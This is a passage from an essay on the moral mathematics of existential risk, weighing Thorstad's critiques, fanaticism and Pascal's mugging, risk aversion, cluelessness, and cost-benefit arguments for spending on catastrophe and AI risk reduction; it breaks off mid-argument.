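In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad applies similar reasoning to other people's estimates. He accepts the total view for the sake of argument and still finds them far too high. The figures here come from the working-paper version, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023).

One mistake is to confuse the risk in a single century with the cumulative risk over the whole future. When Bostrom values a 10⁻⁸ reduction in extinction risk at 100 million lives, he multiplies it by all 10¹⁶ lives that the Earth could support in a billion years. This is correct only if the reduction adds 10⁻⁸ to the chance of surviving all ten million centuries. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long requires an average risk of less than two in a million per century, about 100,000 times lower than 20 per cent.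 People alive today can't make later generations keep the risk that low. If we run a risk of one in ten this century, the next 100,000 centuries would have to be completely safe to bring the average down to about one in a million.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything a programme does not address. Thorstad's example is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion biosecurity programme. They assumed that survival would secure 10¹⁶ years of life (ten billion people at any time for a million years). In one of their models, the extinction risk from biological threats is 5 to 14 in 100,000 per century, and saving a year of life costs $18 to $50.

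Thorstad keeps these inputs but adds a total extinction risk of 20 per cent a century from all causes, which raises the cost of saving a year of life to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers the biological risk only in this century, instead of in every century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so on these assumptions they do at least 350 times as much good per dollar. Since many governments would pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life, the lower end of the range could still pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

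This recalculation assumes there is no time of perils. If humanity instead faces one perilous century followed by a risk of one in 10,000 per century, surviving this century again secures an expected 10¹⁶ years of life. The cost returns to between $18 and $50, even though the spending protects only one century.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that many estimates assume humanity will be about as numerous as its resources allow, although people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman has fallen from more than five in 1965 to about 2.3, and a population eventually shrinks if the average stays below about two. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Adding the eight billion people alive now gives 28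 to 38 billion lives, so the programme in the $100 million comparison would save 28,000 to 38,000 lives, not many more than the nets would.

Such projections become very uncertain over thousands of years. Groups that have many children could eventually make up most of the population, though Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups too and that children don't always share their parents' preferences. A participant in the forum discussion *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers 2025) suggests that people might create huge numbers of digital minds, since some want to and no clear group opposes it. Thorstad agrees that digital minds designed to value expansion would be more likely than humans to fill the space available, which makes their safety more important to anyone who wants a very large future population.

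The pace of expansion also matters. Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and found that spending on survival beats spending on global health if extinction risk is below about 1.3 per cent a century. If settlers spend 1,000 years developing each planet before they move on, as Thorstad assumes, the risk has to be below about 0.15 per cent a century.

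### How probable the time of perils has to be

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, objects that someone who maximises expected value doesn't need to believe that the time of perils hypothesis is true, or even likely. The blogger supposes a 10 per cent chance that humanity could ever reduce its extinction risk to almost nothing, and a 10 per cent chance that it would survive long enough to do so. Together, these chances make preventing extinction about 100 times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed, but that reduction hardly matters if the future could contain 10⁵² people.

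The objection is right about expected value. Showing that the arguments for the time of perils are inconclusive doesn't show that its probability is close to zero, and a probability of 1 per cent may be enough. But the large figures require it to be the probability of lasting safety, which is a stronger claim than that people will solve today's problems. If the risk fell to almost nothing after this century but returned to 20 per cent in every tenth century, surviving this century would be worth only about 50v, because humanity could expect to get through only a few of those dangerous centuries.

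A commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* adds that the reply changes the argument for preventing extinction. The argument started from the dangers of new technology and the number of people who might live, but now it also assumes a technology that can remove nearly every other danger. Someone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible has little reason to accept this added assumption.

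In an interview quoted in the discussion that Mathers started, Thorstad himself argues that longtermists can't keep making concessions of this kind. He describes his strategy as "shedding zeros" from their estimates. When he raises falling birth rates, someone replies that the longtermist argument still holds with eight fewer zeros, and when he raises the time of perils, someone replies that it still holds with nine fewer. Each reply might work by itself, but together they give up 17 zeros.

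Whether that is too many depends on the starting estimate. With Bostrom's Earth-only figure of 10¹⁶ lives, the programme does 500,000 times as much good as the nets, so removing six zeros makes the nets better. With 10⁵² lives, it would take 42 zeros to make the nets better. Subtracting zeros separately for each doubt can also be wrong, because the doubts overlap. The same advanced AI might both keep humanity safe and run vast numbers of digital minds, so a future with lasting safety may well have the digital minds too. Still, an argument that works only with 10⁵² lives depends on the most speculative estimate.

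Participants disagreed about whether anyone had adequately answered Thorstad. One thought earlier work had refuted his main arguments, and another knew of no major published response to them.

### Discounting

Economists often give a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a benefit next year counts for 1/1.05 as much as the same benefit now. This compounds, so one death today counts for as much as about a billion deaths 425 years from now (1.05⁴²⁵ ≈ 1 billion). By the same rule, someone in 1601 should have considered one death that year to be as bad as about a billion deaths in 2026.

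Discounting future money makes sense because people can invest money in the meantime, and because a richer person gains less from an extra dollar. Discounting uncertain benefits also makes sense, since a plan to help people in 425 years does nothing if nobody is alive then. Pure time preference, by contrast, gives a benefit less weight simply because it comes later, even if it is certain to arrive and will matter just as much to the person who receives it. Many philosophers reject it because a person's date of birth doesn't affect how much pain she can feel or how much she loses by dying.

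Some philosophers defend pure time preference, or something close to it, by arguing that we may care more about people closer to us. Many parents put their children before strangers, but this doesn't support a constant discount rate of 5 per cent a year. Most of us feel equally distant from people who will live in 300 years and in 400 years, yet at that rate the earlier group counts 131 times as much.

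Thorstad points out that opponents of longtermism may not need pure time preference, because extinction risk already discounts the future. But this discount is much weaker than pure time preference. With a risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity has about a 39 per cent chance of lasting another 425 years, so a death then counts for 39 per cent as much as one today, instead of a billionth. The discount from extinction risk weakens the case for prevention only because it continues for many centuries, and it stops growing if the danger passes.

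The rate of pure time preference could decide whether the programme or the nets would save more lives for $100 million. Suppose that extinction now would kill eight billion people and prevent 100 million births every year afterwards, and that humanity would face no further risk if it survived. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the prevented births count as ten billion lives, so preventing extinction counts as saving 18 billion. The programme then saves 18,000 expected lives, slightly fewer than the nets. At 0.1 per cent, the births count as 100 billion lives and the programme saves 108,000, far more than the nets.

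### The comparison with ten billion lives per century

Without pure time preference, the comparison depends mainly on the risk of extinction in later centuries. Suppose each century humanity survives contains ten billion good lives. The nets still save 20,000 people. The table shows what the programme achieves if it lowers this century's extinction risk by one in a million or by one in a billion.

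| Extinction risk | Lives secured by survival | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 50 billion | 50,000 | 50 |
| 0.2% in every century | 5 trillion | 5 million | 5,000 |
| One perilous century, then 1 in 10,000 per century | 100 trillion | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Ten centuries at 20%, then 1 in 10,000 per century | 13 trillion | 13 million | 13,000 |
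| Fifty centuries at 20%, then 1 in 10,000 per century | 52 billion | 52,000 | 52 |

If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, the programme is only two and a half times as good as the nets, so ordinary doubts about its effectiveness could reverse the ranking. At 50 per cent per century, the two options are equally good. If one dangerous century leads to lasting safety, the programme is 5,000 times as good as the nets.

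A foundation that gives lasting safety a 1 per cent chance, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20 per cent, should value the programme at about a million lives, almost all of them from that 1 per cent chance. If the programme lowers the risk by only one in a billion, it matches the nets only if the foundation gives lasting safety at least about a 20 per cent chance.

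## Acting on tiny probabilities of enormous value

Two people can agree on every number so far and still disagree about how the foundation should spend its $100 million, if only one of them accepts the fifth premise, that we should maximise expected value. Suppose both believe that 10¹⁴ good lives are at stake and that the programme lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, so that it saves 100 million lives in expectation. The chance that it makes no difference to humanity's survival is still 999,999 in a million, and in that case the foundation will have let 20,000 people die for nothing. One of them would fund the programme anyway because of its expected value, while the other would not give up so many lives for so small a chance.

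### Pascal's mugging

The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this worry in 2007. In his version, which EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turns the story into a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, who maximises expected value and thinks 2,000 happy days exactly twice as good as 1,000. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal instead. If Pascal hands over ten livres, which are worth one happy day to him, the mugger will use magic tomorrow to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, according to the passage in *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*. The offer is therefore worth

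10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days,

and Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics. Had he named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more days.

A natural reply is that bigger promises deserve less belief. If the probability Pascal assigns to the promise falls at least as fast as the prize grows, the mugger gains nothing by offering more. This is a good answer to the mugger, but a weaker one to Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live. Those estimates may be badly wrong, but they come from the number of stars and the energy they give off, and nobody chose them to get someone's money.

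### A chain of good trades

Pascal's trouble comes from a principle philosophers call fanaticism. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it roughly as the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any value v, however great, there is a finite value V large enough that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value on the total view must accept this, since enough extra lives will always make V greater than v/ε. Harris reports that Greaves and MacAskill count objections to fanaticism among the strongest arguments against strong longtermism.

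It is surprisingly hard to avoid acting on tiny probabilities of enormous value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9 per cent. You accept, and he keeps offering swaps, each for a ticket worth ten times as many years as the last and 99.9 per cent as likely to work. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

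Each trade looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. You could accept that the last ticket is the best one, which is fanaticism, or what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. You could stop somewhere along the chain, which they call timidity, but then you must refuse a larger prize, however large the devil makes it, to avoid a tiny drop in the probability of winning. Or you could deny that "better than" is transitive, so that every ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first. But someone who also prefers the first ticket to the last would pay to swap back, and could then go through the same trades again. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside.

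A shorter chain of trades leads to the $100 million comparison. It starts with 20,000 lives saved for certain, and each trade halves the probability and triples the number of lives. After 20 trades, the probability is about one in a million and the number of lives is about 70 trillion, which is less than Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate. These trades are less tempting than the devil's, and a careful person might refuse the first. But someone who would accept all of them, and who believes the estimates of Δp and V, is committed to choosing the programme.

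### The case for being fanatical

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism, and he argues for it mostly by showing the unwelcome implications of rejecting it. He first points out that our intuitions handle small probabilities poorly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If we treat a 1 per cent chance as zero, our horror at acting on a one-in-a-million chance may be weak evidence against fanaticism.

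He then argues that a ranking shouldn't change when we multiply all the values in it by the same number. Suppose a one-in-a-million chance of saving enough people is better than saving one person for certain, but no such chance, however many people it might save, is better than saving 20,000 for certain. If we multiply both sides of the first comparison by 20,000, the chance is no longer better. Someone could avoid this by saying that a one-in-a-million chance is never better than a certain benefit, however trivial. But then there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that an enormous prize at the lower probability is no better than a trivial one at the higher.

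Wilkinson's most surprising argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley. On the total view, the value of the world includes whatever happened there, and we don't know how good or bad that was. Someone might choose the nets over the programme if they knew the value of everything outside their control. But for some kinds of uncertainty about the Indus Valley, including its value in both options gives the programme at least as high a chance as the nets of reaching any given level of total value, and a higher chance for some levels. Almost any theory of choice then ranks the programme higher. This person would therefore have to choose the programme now, knowing that after years of archaeology they would prefer the nets, whatever they learned.

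The argument works only if your uncertainty is extremely wide, with a real chance of enormous value or disvalue. Nobody is that uncertain about a Bronze Age civilisation of limited size. But Tarsney argues that our uncertainty about how many inhabited planets exist is wide enough for the argument to cover many choices of this kind, with probabilities down to at least one in a billion. If he is right, people who reject fanaticism in principle would often still make the same choices.

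Fanaticism also has troubling implications. Wilkinson imagines a donor who could spend $2,000 on bed nets and save one life, or give it to research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day sustain infinitely many blissful lives. A fanatic funds the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. She would also move money to it from the extinction programme, unless survival raised the chance of an infinite future by more. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on modest assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit. She also runs into trouble with gambles like the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so whatever she wins, she would rather trade it for another turn.

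### A limit on value

We can stop the devil's trades by supposing that value has an upper limit. Once a prize is close to the limit, making it larger adds almost nothing and can't justify even a small loss of probability. In the $100 million comparison, the programme's expected benefit is at most one millionth of the limit. If the limit is the value of saving 15 billion people, the programme is worth at most 15,000 lives and the nets do more good. The programme does more good only if the limit is above 20 billion lives.

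It is hard to decide what counts towards the limit. If the roughly 100 billion people who have already lived count, we may have used most of it up, and then saving 20,000 children has very little value either. Beckstead and Thomas object that we couldn't plausibly call relieving extreme poverty trivial just because wonderful things had happened long ago in distant galaxies.

A limit on value also implies absurd caution when the odds are good. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring you very close to the limit. A coin toss gives you that many years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. You may switch to a toss that gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads but adds one second of misery on tails. The limit implies that you should decline, because the extra years are worth less than avoiding the extra second.

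Even with a limit on value, a long shot can be the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas describe a Utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that earlier generations hid a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is near the limit and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the theory is true, there is still room for improvement. A policy that helps a few people, and only if the theory is true, could therefore be better than one that helps everyone alive if it is false.

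### Ignoring small probabilities

Another response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and most of us do something like it when we cross a road. With a threshold of one in 100,000, Pascal refuses to hand over his wallet. The foundation buys the nets, because the programme's one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction also counts as zero.

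But suppose a thousand foundations face the same choice. If their effects add up, a thousand programmes lower the risk of extinction by one in a thousand, which is a hundred times the threshold. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, that saves an expected 100 billion lives. The same $100 billion spent on nets would save 20 million. If each foundation follows the rule separately, they all buy nets, but a single fund with the same money would choose the programmes. We could apply the threshold to the whole policy instead of to each grant, but then the advice depends on what we count as one policy, since ten programmes together are enough to reach the threshold of one in 100,000.

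It also matters which probability we compare with the threshold. Suppose the programme lowers the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. Both figures are far above one in 100,000, so a rule that ignores improbable outcomes does not change the programme's value. The programme loses its value only under a rule that ignores small differences in probability, because the difference here is one in a million. Petra Kosonen argues, in a paper that Harris summarises, that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism.

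A rule that ignores improbable outcomes could ignore any outcome, because every outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Ten happy years might have a probability of one half, but each exact way of spending them is a one-in-a-trillion event. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of possible values, except to break ties. Even then, if a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is just below the threshold, it is no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one life. And a person who refuses every bet at a threshold probability of 0.00001 has to accept some bets at 0.000011, which hardly seem less reckless.

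### Is preventing extinction from AI a mugging?

Many people who worry about AI reject the comparison with Pascal. The median estimates in the surveys described earlier range from about 0.4 per cent for extinction to 10 per cent for a broader category of disaster. People insure their homes against fires that are much less likely than that. If governments together could cut the risk by even a tenth of a percentage point, the benefit to the eight billion people now alive would be reason enough to try, without any theory of tiny probabilities.

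A single donor has a much smaller chance of making a difference. If $100 million lowers the risk by one in a million, a proportional share for $5,000 is one in 20 billion. Multiplied by 10¹⁴ lives, her gift is worth 5,000 lives in expectation, against one life saved by nets, but she will almost certainly change nothing. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub persuades a descendant of Pascal with a similar argument, appealing to the minute chance that an everyday action affects the whole future of humanity. The donor's chance of helping is much better than that of someone who buys a stranger a pint, because she is giving to people who work on the problem, but it is still far too small to measure.

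EA Forum answers that the case for such work is no more a mugging than the case for voting. A vote with a one-in-60-million chance of deciding an election can still be worthwhile, because the result affects the whole country. The programme's one-in-a-million chance is better than that, but the donor's one-in-20-billion chance is about 300 times worse. A voter also knows how votes produce a result and can work out the chance of a tie from past elections, whereas the donor can only guess at her chance, and her conclusion depends much more on the size of the payoff.

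Wilkinson replies that how the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, so if all of them take good long shots, some will succeed. This works best when the gambles are independent, as they are when a thousand laboratories each look for a different cure. Donors to AI safety, however, are all betting on the same event. Their gifts can add up to a real reduction in risk, but they can't expect some bets to succeed while others fail, because humanity either survives or doesn't. A donor who asks what "we" should do is considering a substantial reduction in a substantial risk, but if she asks what difference her own $5,000 makes, she is considering one chance in 20 billion. That is about 500,000 times better than the odds Pascal gave the mugger, but she is still relying on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit.

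### When caution favours extinction

Someone who dislikes long shots might be averse to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory for such people that gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities and better outcomes less. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this doesn't avoid fanaticism, because the weight of a good outcome never falls to zero and a large enough prize makes up for its small weight. But the theory can change the ranking of options in unexpected ways.

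Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, introduces the theory with the example of a birdwatcher who can either see 49 new species for certain or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has an expected value of 50, but it seems reasonable to take the 49. The theory represents her caution by raising her chance of getting at least a given amount to some power. With a power of 1.5, a chance of 0.5 becomes 0.35, so she would value the gamble at about 35 species.

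Pettigrew applies this to the future of humanity, using four outcomes and invented figures. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life. The last column gives the weights for a power of 1.5.

| Outcome | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy future | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling future | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
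| Long miserable future | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one, and the two are equally extreme, so the happy future dominates the expected value. But risk-averse weighting makes the miserable future count for almost five times as much as the happy one.

Suppose a charity lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other three outcomes become more likely in proportion. The expected value of the future rises by about a billion happy years, but the risk-weighted value falls by about nine million, because the extra chance of misery outweighs everything else. An imaginary charity that worked to end humanity peacefully and painlessly would raise the risk-weighted value, so the risk-averse consequentialist should prefer it.

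Pettigrew also argues that this could be the right choice for people who aren't risk-averse. A climber leading a roped group of eight, who can't consult the others, should turn back from a dangerous slope if three of the eight would rather not risk it. When we choose for others and might harm them, he thinks, we should give extra weight to the more cautious, and most people are fairly cautious.

The argument depends on the possibility of a long miserable future. If extinction were the worst possible outcome, risk aversion would strengthen the case for preventing it. A programme that lowered a 1 per cent risk of extinction by one in a million would then raise the weight on survival by about 1.5 in a million. With 10¹⁴ good lives at stake, it would be worth about 150 million lives, compared with 100 million without risk aversion.

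The long happy future also has to be very improbable. If its probability is 1 per cent and the miserable future is still 100 times less likely, the same risk-averse person favours prevention. With a power of 1.5, the ranking changes once the happy future's probability exceeds about one in 10,000. Many longtermists would put it well above that, though someone more averse to risk would need a higher probability to favour prevention.

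Pettigrew considers several other replies. One is that art and science might make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. By his calculation, they would have to multiply the happy future's value by more than about 2.5 to change the result for a power of 1.5, and for a power of 1.6 even a factor of eight isn't enough. Another is that humanity's existence is good in itself, whatever its members feel. Pettigrew answers that we value humanity for what people can do and be, and that in the miserable future they never fulfil that potential. Raising the probability of extinction to Ord's one in six doesn't help either. The case for preventing extinction gains most if the charity also makes a good future more likely should humanity survive. For a power of 1.5, a small improvement of this kind makes prevention the better choice, though more cautious people need a larger one.

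A consequentialist can also reject the theory of risk. She might say that a birdwatcher may be cautious about her own holiday, but that in ethics even a small chance of helping someone should count in proportion to its size, however badly others might fare. Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction. He doesn't know what to conclude, and accepts that many readers will take the result as a reason to reject the longtermist's theory of value or consequentialism itself.

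### Cluelessness

So far we have assumed that we can list the important effects of a choice and give them probabilities. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we can't. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose distant descendants is Hitler. Nearly everything we do affects who meets whom and which children they have, and the consequences spread for centuries. If the rightness of an act depends on all these consequences, the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of what matters.

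Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many cases are less troubling than this. When you help someone across the road, you may delay a driver and so change which child he fathers. But you have no more reason to expect that child to become a tyrant than a great doctor, and the same is true of the child he would father if you didn't help. The unknown effects cancel out in expectation, so you can choose based on the foreseeable benefit.

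She thought other cases were harder, such as distributing bed nets. Saving children affects population, economic growth and politics, and there are serious arguments that each of these effects is good in the long run and serious arguments that it is bad. We have no idea how to weigh these arguments, so we can't assume that the effects cancel out. AI safety work has the same problem, since it can increase the danger as well as reduce it.

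Andreas Mogensen took this further in 2021. If the evidence doesn't support a single probability, perhaps we should use a range of them, and rule out an option only when another is better on every probability in the range. Suppose reasonable estimates of how the nets affect extinction risk run from a reduction of one in a billion to an increase of one in a billion. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, that is up to 100,000 lives saved or lost, far more than the 20,000 saved directly. If the estimates for the programme run from a reduction of one in a million to an increase of the same size, that is up to 100 million lives saved or lost. Neither option is better on every estimate, so the foundation may choose either. Mogensen found that, by the same rule, we couldn't even say that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to a charity that grants wishes to sick children.

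Longtermists can answer that this is a reason to look for work whose long-term effects we understand best, and that preventing extinction is at least intended to affect the long term, whereas nets affect it by accident. This answer is persuasive if the range of estimates for the programme is mostly positive. A foundation could instead leave unforeseeable effects out of both calculations and compare only the effects it has some evidence for. But it couldn't defend that choice by appealing to expected value, which includes every effect, foreseeable or not.

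## The calculation when only people alive now are counted

The puzzles about tiny probabilities are hardest when the sum includes everyone who might ever live. We can avoid most of them by counting only people alive now, either because we hold a person-affecting view or because we want a conclusion that doesn't depend on population ethics. Counting this way weakens the case for preventing extinction in the $100 million comparison, but it also gives governments an ordinary reason to spend much more on prevention than they do. On some assumptions about AI, it even gives people alive now a reason to accept a large risk of extinction.

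### What a government should pay to protect its citizens

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on prevention even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they use Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent. The risk is therefore about 17 per cent per century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if it is constant. A catastrophe would kill at least five billion of nine billion people, so an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years,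 roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The United States could lower this risk with better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. It could also take its missiles off hair-trigger alert and fund AI safety research. Shulman and Thornley expect this programme to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all the money would go on biological threats, with at most $10 billion for AI.

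To judge whether that is a good price, they use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a government's cost-benefit analysis uses as the value of preventing one expected death. Economists estimate it from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, or by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

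A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points. At the lowest official value of a life, this is worth

0.00055 × 330 million people × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley then discount the benefit at 7 per cent a year, as if the country paid the whole cost at once and gained nothing until the end of the decade. This reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above $400 billion. About 80 per cent of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. With inputs they consider more realistic (the $11.8 million figure, a 3 per cent discount rate and a cut of 0.5 percentage points), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

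The weakest input is the size of the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine a huge number of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to understand but adds no evidence for it. On their cautious inputs, the programme must lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even. With the $11.8 million figure and a 3 per cent discount rate, 0.025 points is enough.

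The risk estimates may also be too high for this purpose, because Ord's 10 per cent for AI includes outcomes that leave people alive. If the true risk per decade were a tenth of 1.85 per cent, the programme would have to remove more than half of it to cut it by 0.1 percentage points.

The case for the pandemic measures is stronger, because it doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. The world has had about one pandemic as bad as Covid-19 per century, which implies an annual risk of about 1 per cent. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual risk by a fifth, or 0.2 percentage points, would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost.

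### How much is left for longtermism to do

Shulman and Thornley think that longtermists should welcome this argument and mostly rely on it in politics. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a tiny reduction in existential risk justifies almost any sacrifice by people alive now. A government that believed this might cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for underground colonies, and it would lose the support of most voters. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety. American agencies already have to use it for major regulations.

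They also claim that a government following cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one. The most effective measures would pass a cost-benefit test, and further measures achieve less once those are in place. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the first probability lowers the total by half a percentage point. If an early-warning system has already halved the second, the same research lowers the total by only a quarter of a percentage point.

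This example shows that returns diminish, but not how fast. A longtermist who thinks trillions of lives are at stake could accept everything in it and still want the extra quarter of a point. Shulman and Thornley answer her better when they argue for compromise. They say that other citizens' preferences deserve respect, and that people who fear longtermists will go too far may shut longtermists out altogether. They therefore ask longtermists not to press governments for more than the test allows, even in private.

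Refuges in which a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild are an exception. They would do very little for most people alive now, so they fail the ordinary test. But citizens may be willing to pay for them on moral grounds, as many already pay to protect wilderness they will never visit. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists can try to persuade people to pay more. In the research on Parfit's question described earlier, the share of participants who thought extinction uniquely bad rose from 23 to 50 per cent when researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when researchers also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

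### How much to spend on the risk from AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alone. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by staying at home to avoid Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think that AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

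In his model, people choose what share of income to spend on reducing a single risk of extinction at the end of a period. At the best choice,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where s is the share spent on safety, δ is the risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With η at 0.01, δ at 1 per cent and V at 180, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent.

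The full model allows for diminishing returns on spending. The baseline gives no weight to future generations and assumes a risk of 1 per cent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. The table shows what happens when one input changes.

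| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one more present generation | 29.5% |

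Better safety research can raise or lower the best share. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 per cent of the removable risk, people can stop spending sooner because most of that risk is already gone. If spending is five times less effective than in the baseline, or the risk is only 0.1 per cent, the best share is zero. Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The average share was 8.1 per cent. About two-thirds of the runs gave at least 1 per cent, but a third gave zero.

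The baseline answer in the March 2025 version of the paper looks too high given the value of life it uses. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American, at $85,000 of GDP per person. In return, each person's risk of death would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. This seems to be because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of sacrifice as one. If we count all ten, the first dollar buys roughly 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best share of GDP to spend in the baseline is zero. For any spending to be worthwhile, the risk over the decade would have to exceed about 2.4 per cent, or the first dollars would have to be much more effective than in the baseline.

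It is reasonable to expect the first few billion dollars to do more good per dollar than the next few trillion. In the baseline, the first $100 million lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 83 million. Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that the same amount lowers the risk of global catastrophe, rather than extinction, by one in four million. The $100 million comparison assumes a reduction of one in a million. All three rates are guesses, and the choice between them determines whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending on AI safety.

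### Extinction risk in exchange for growth

The dangers considered so far bring no benefit. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when a society should continue with AI that could make people much richer but might kill them, and when it should stop. In one of his examples, AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe. According to The Digital Speaker's *AI*, a summary of his findings, people might accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe for 50 times their present income.

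Whether people should keep running the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility. In a simple version of the problem, running the AI for another year adds 10 per cent to income and carries a 1 per cent risk of losing everything. The risk is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person consumes in it. Suppose a year of life is now worth six times that consumption.

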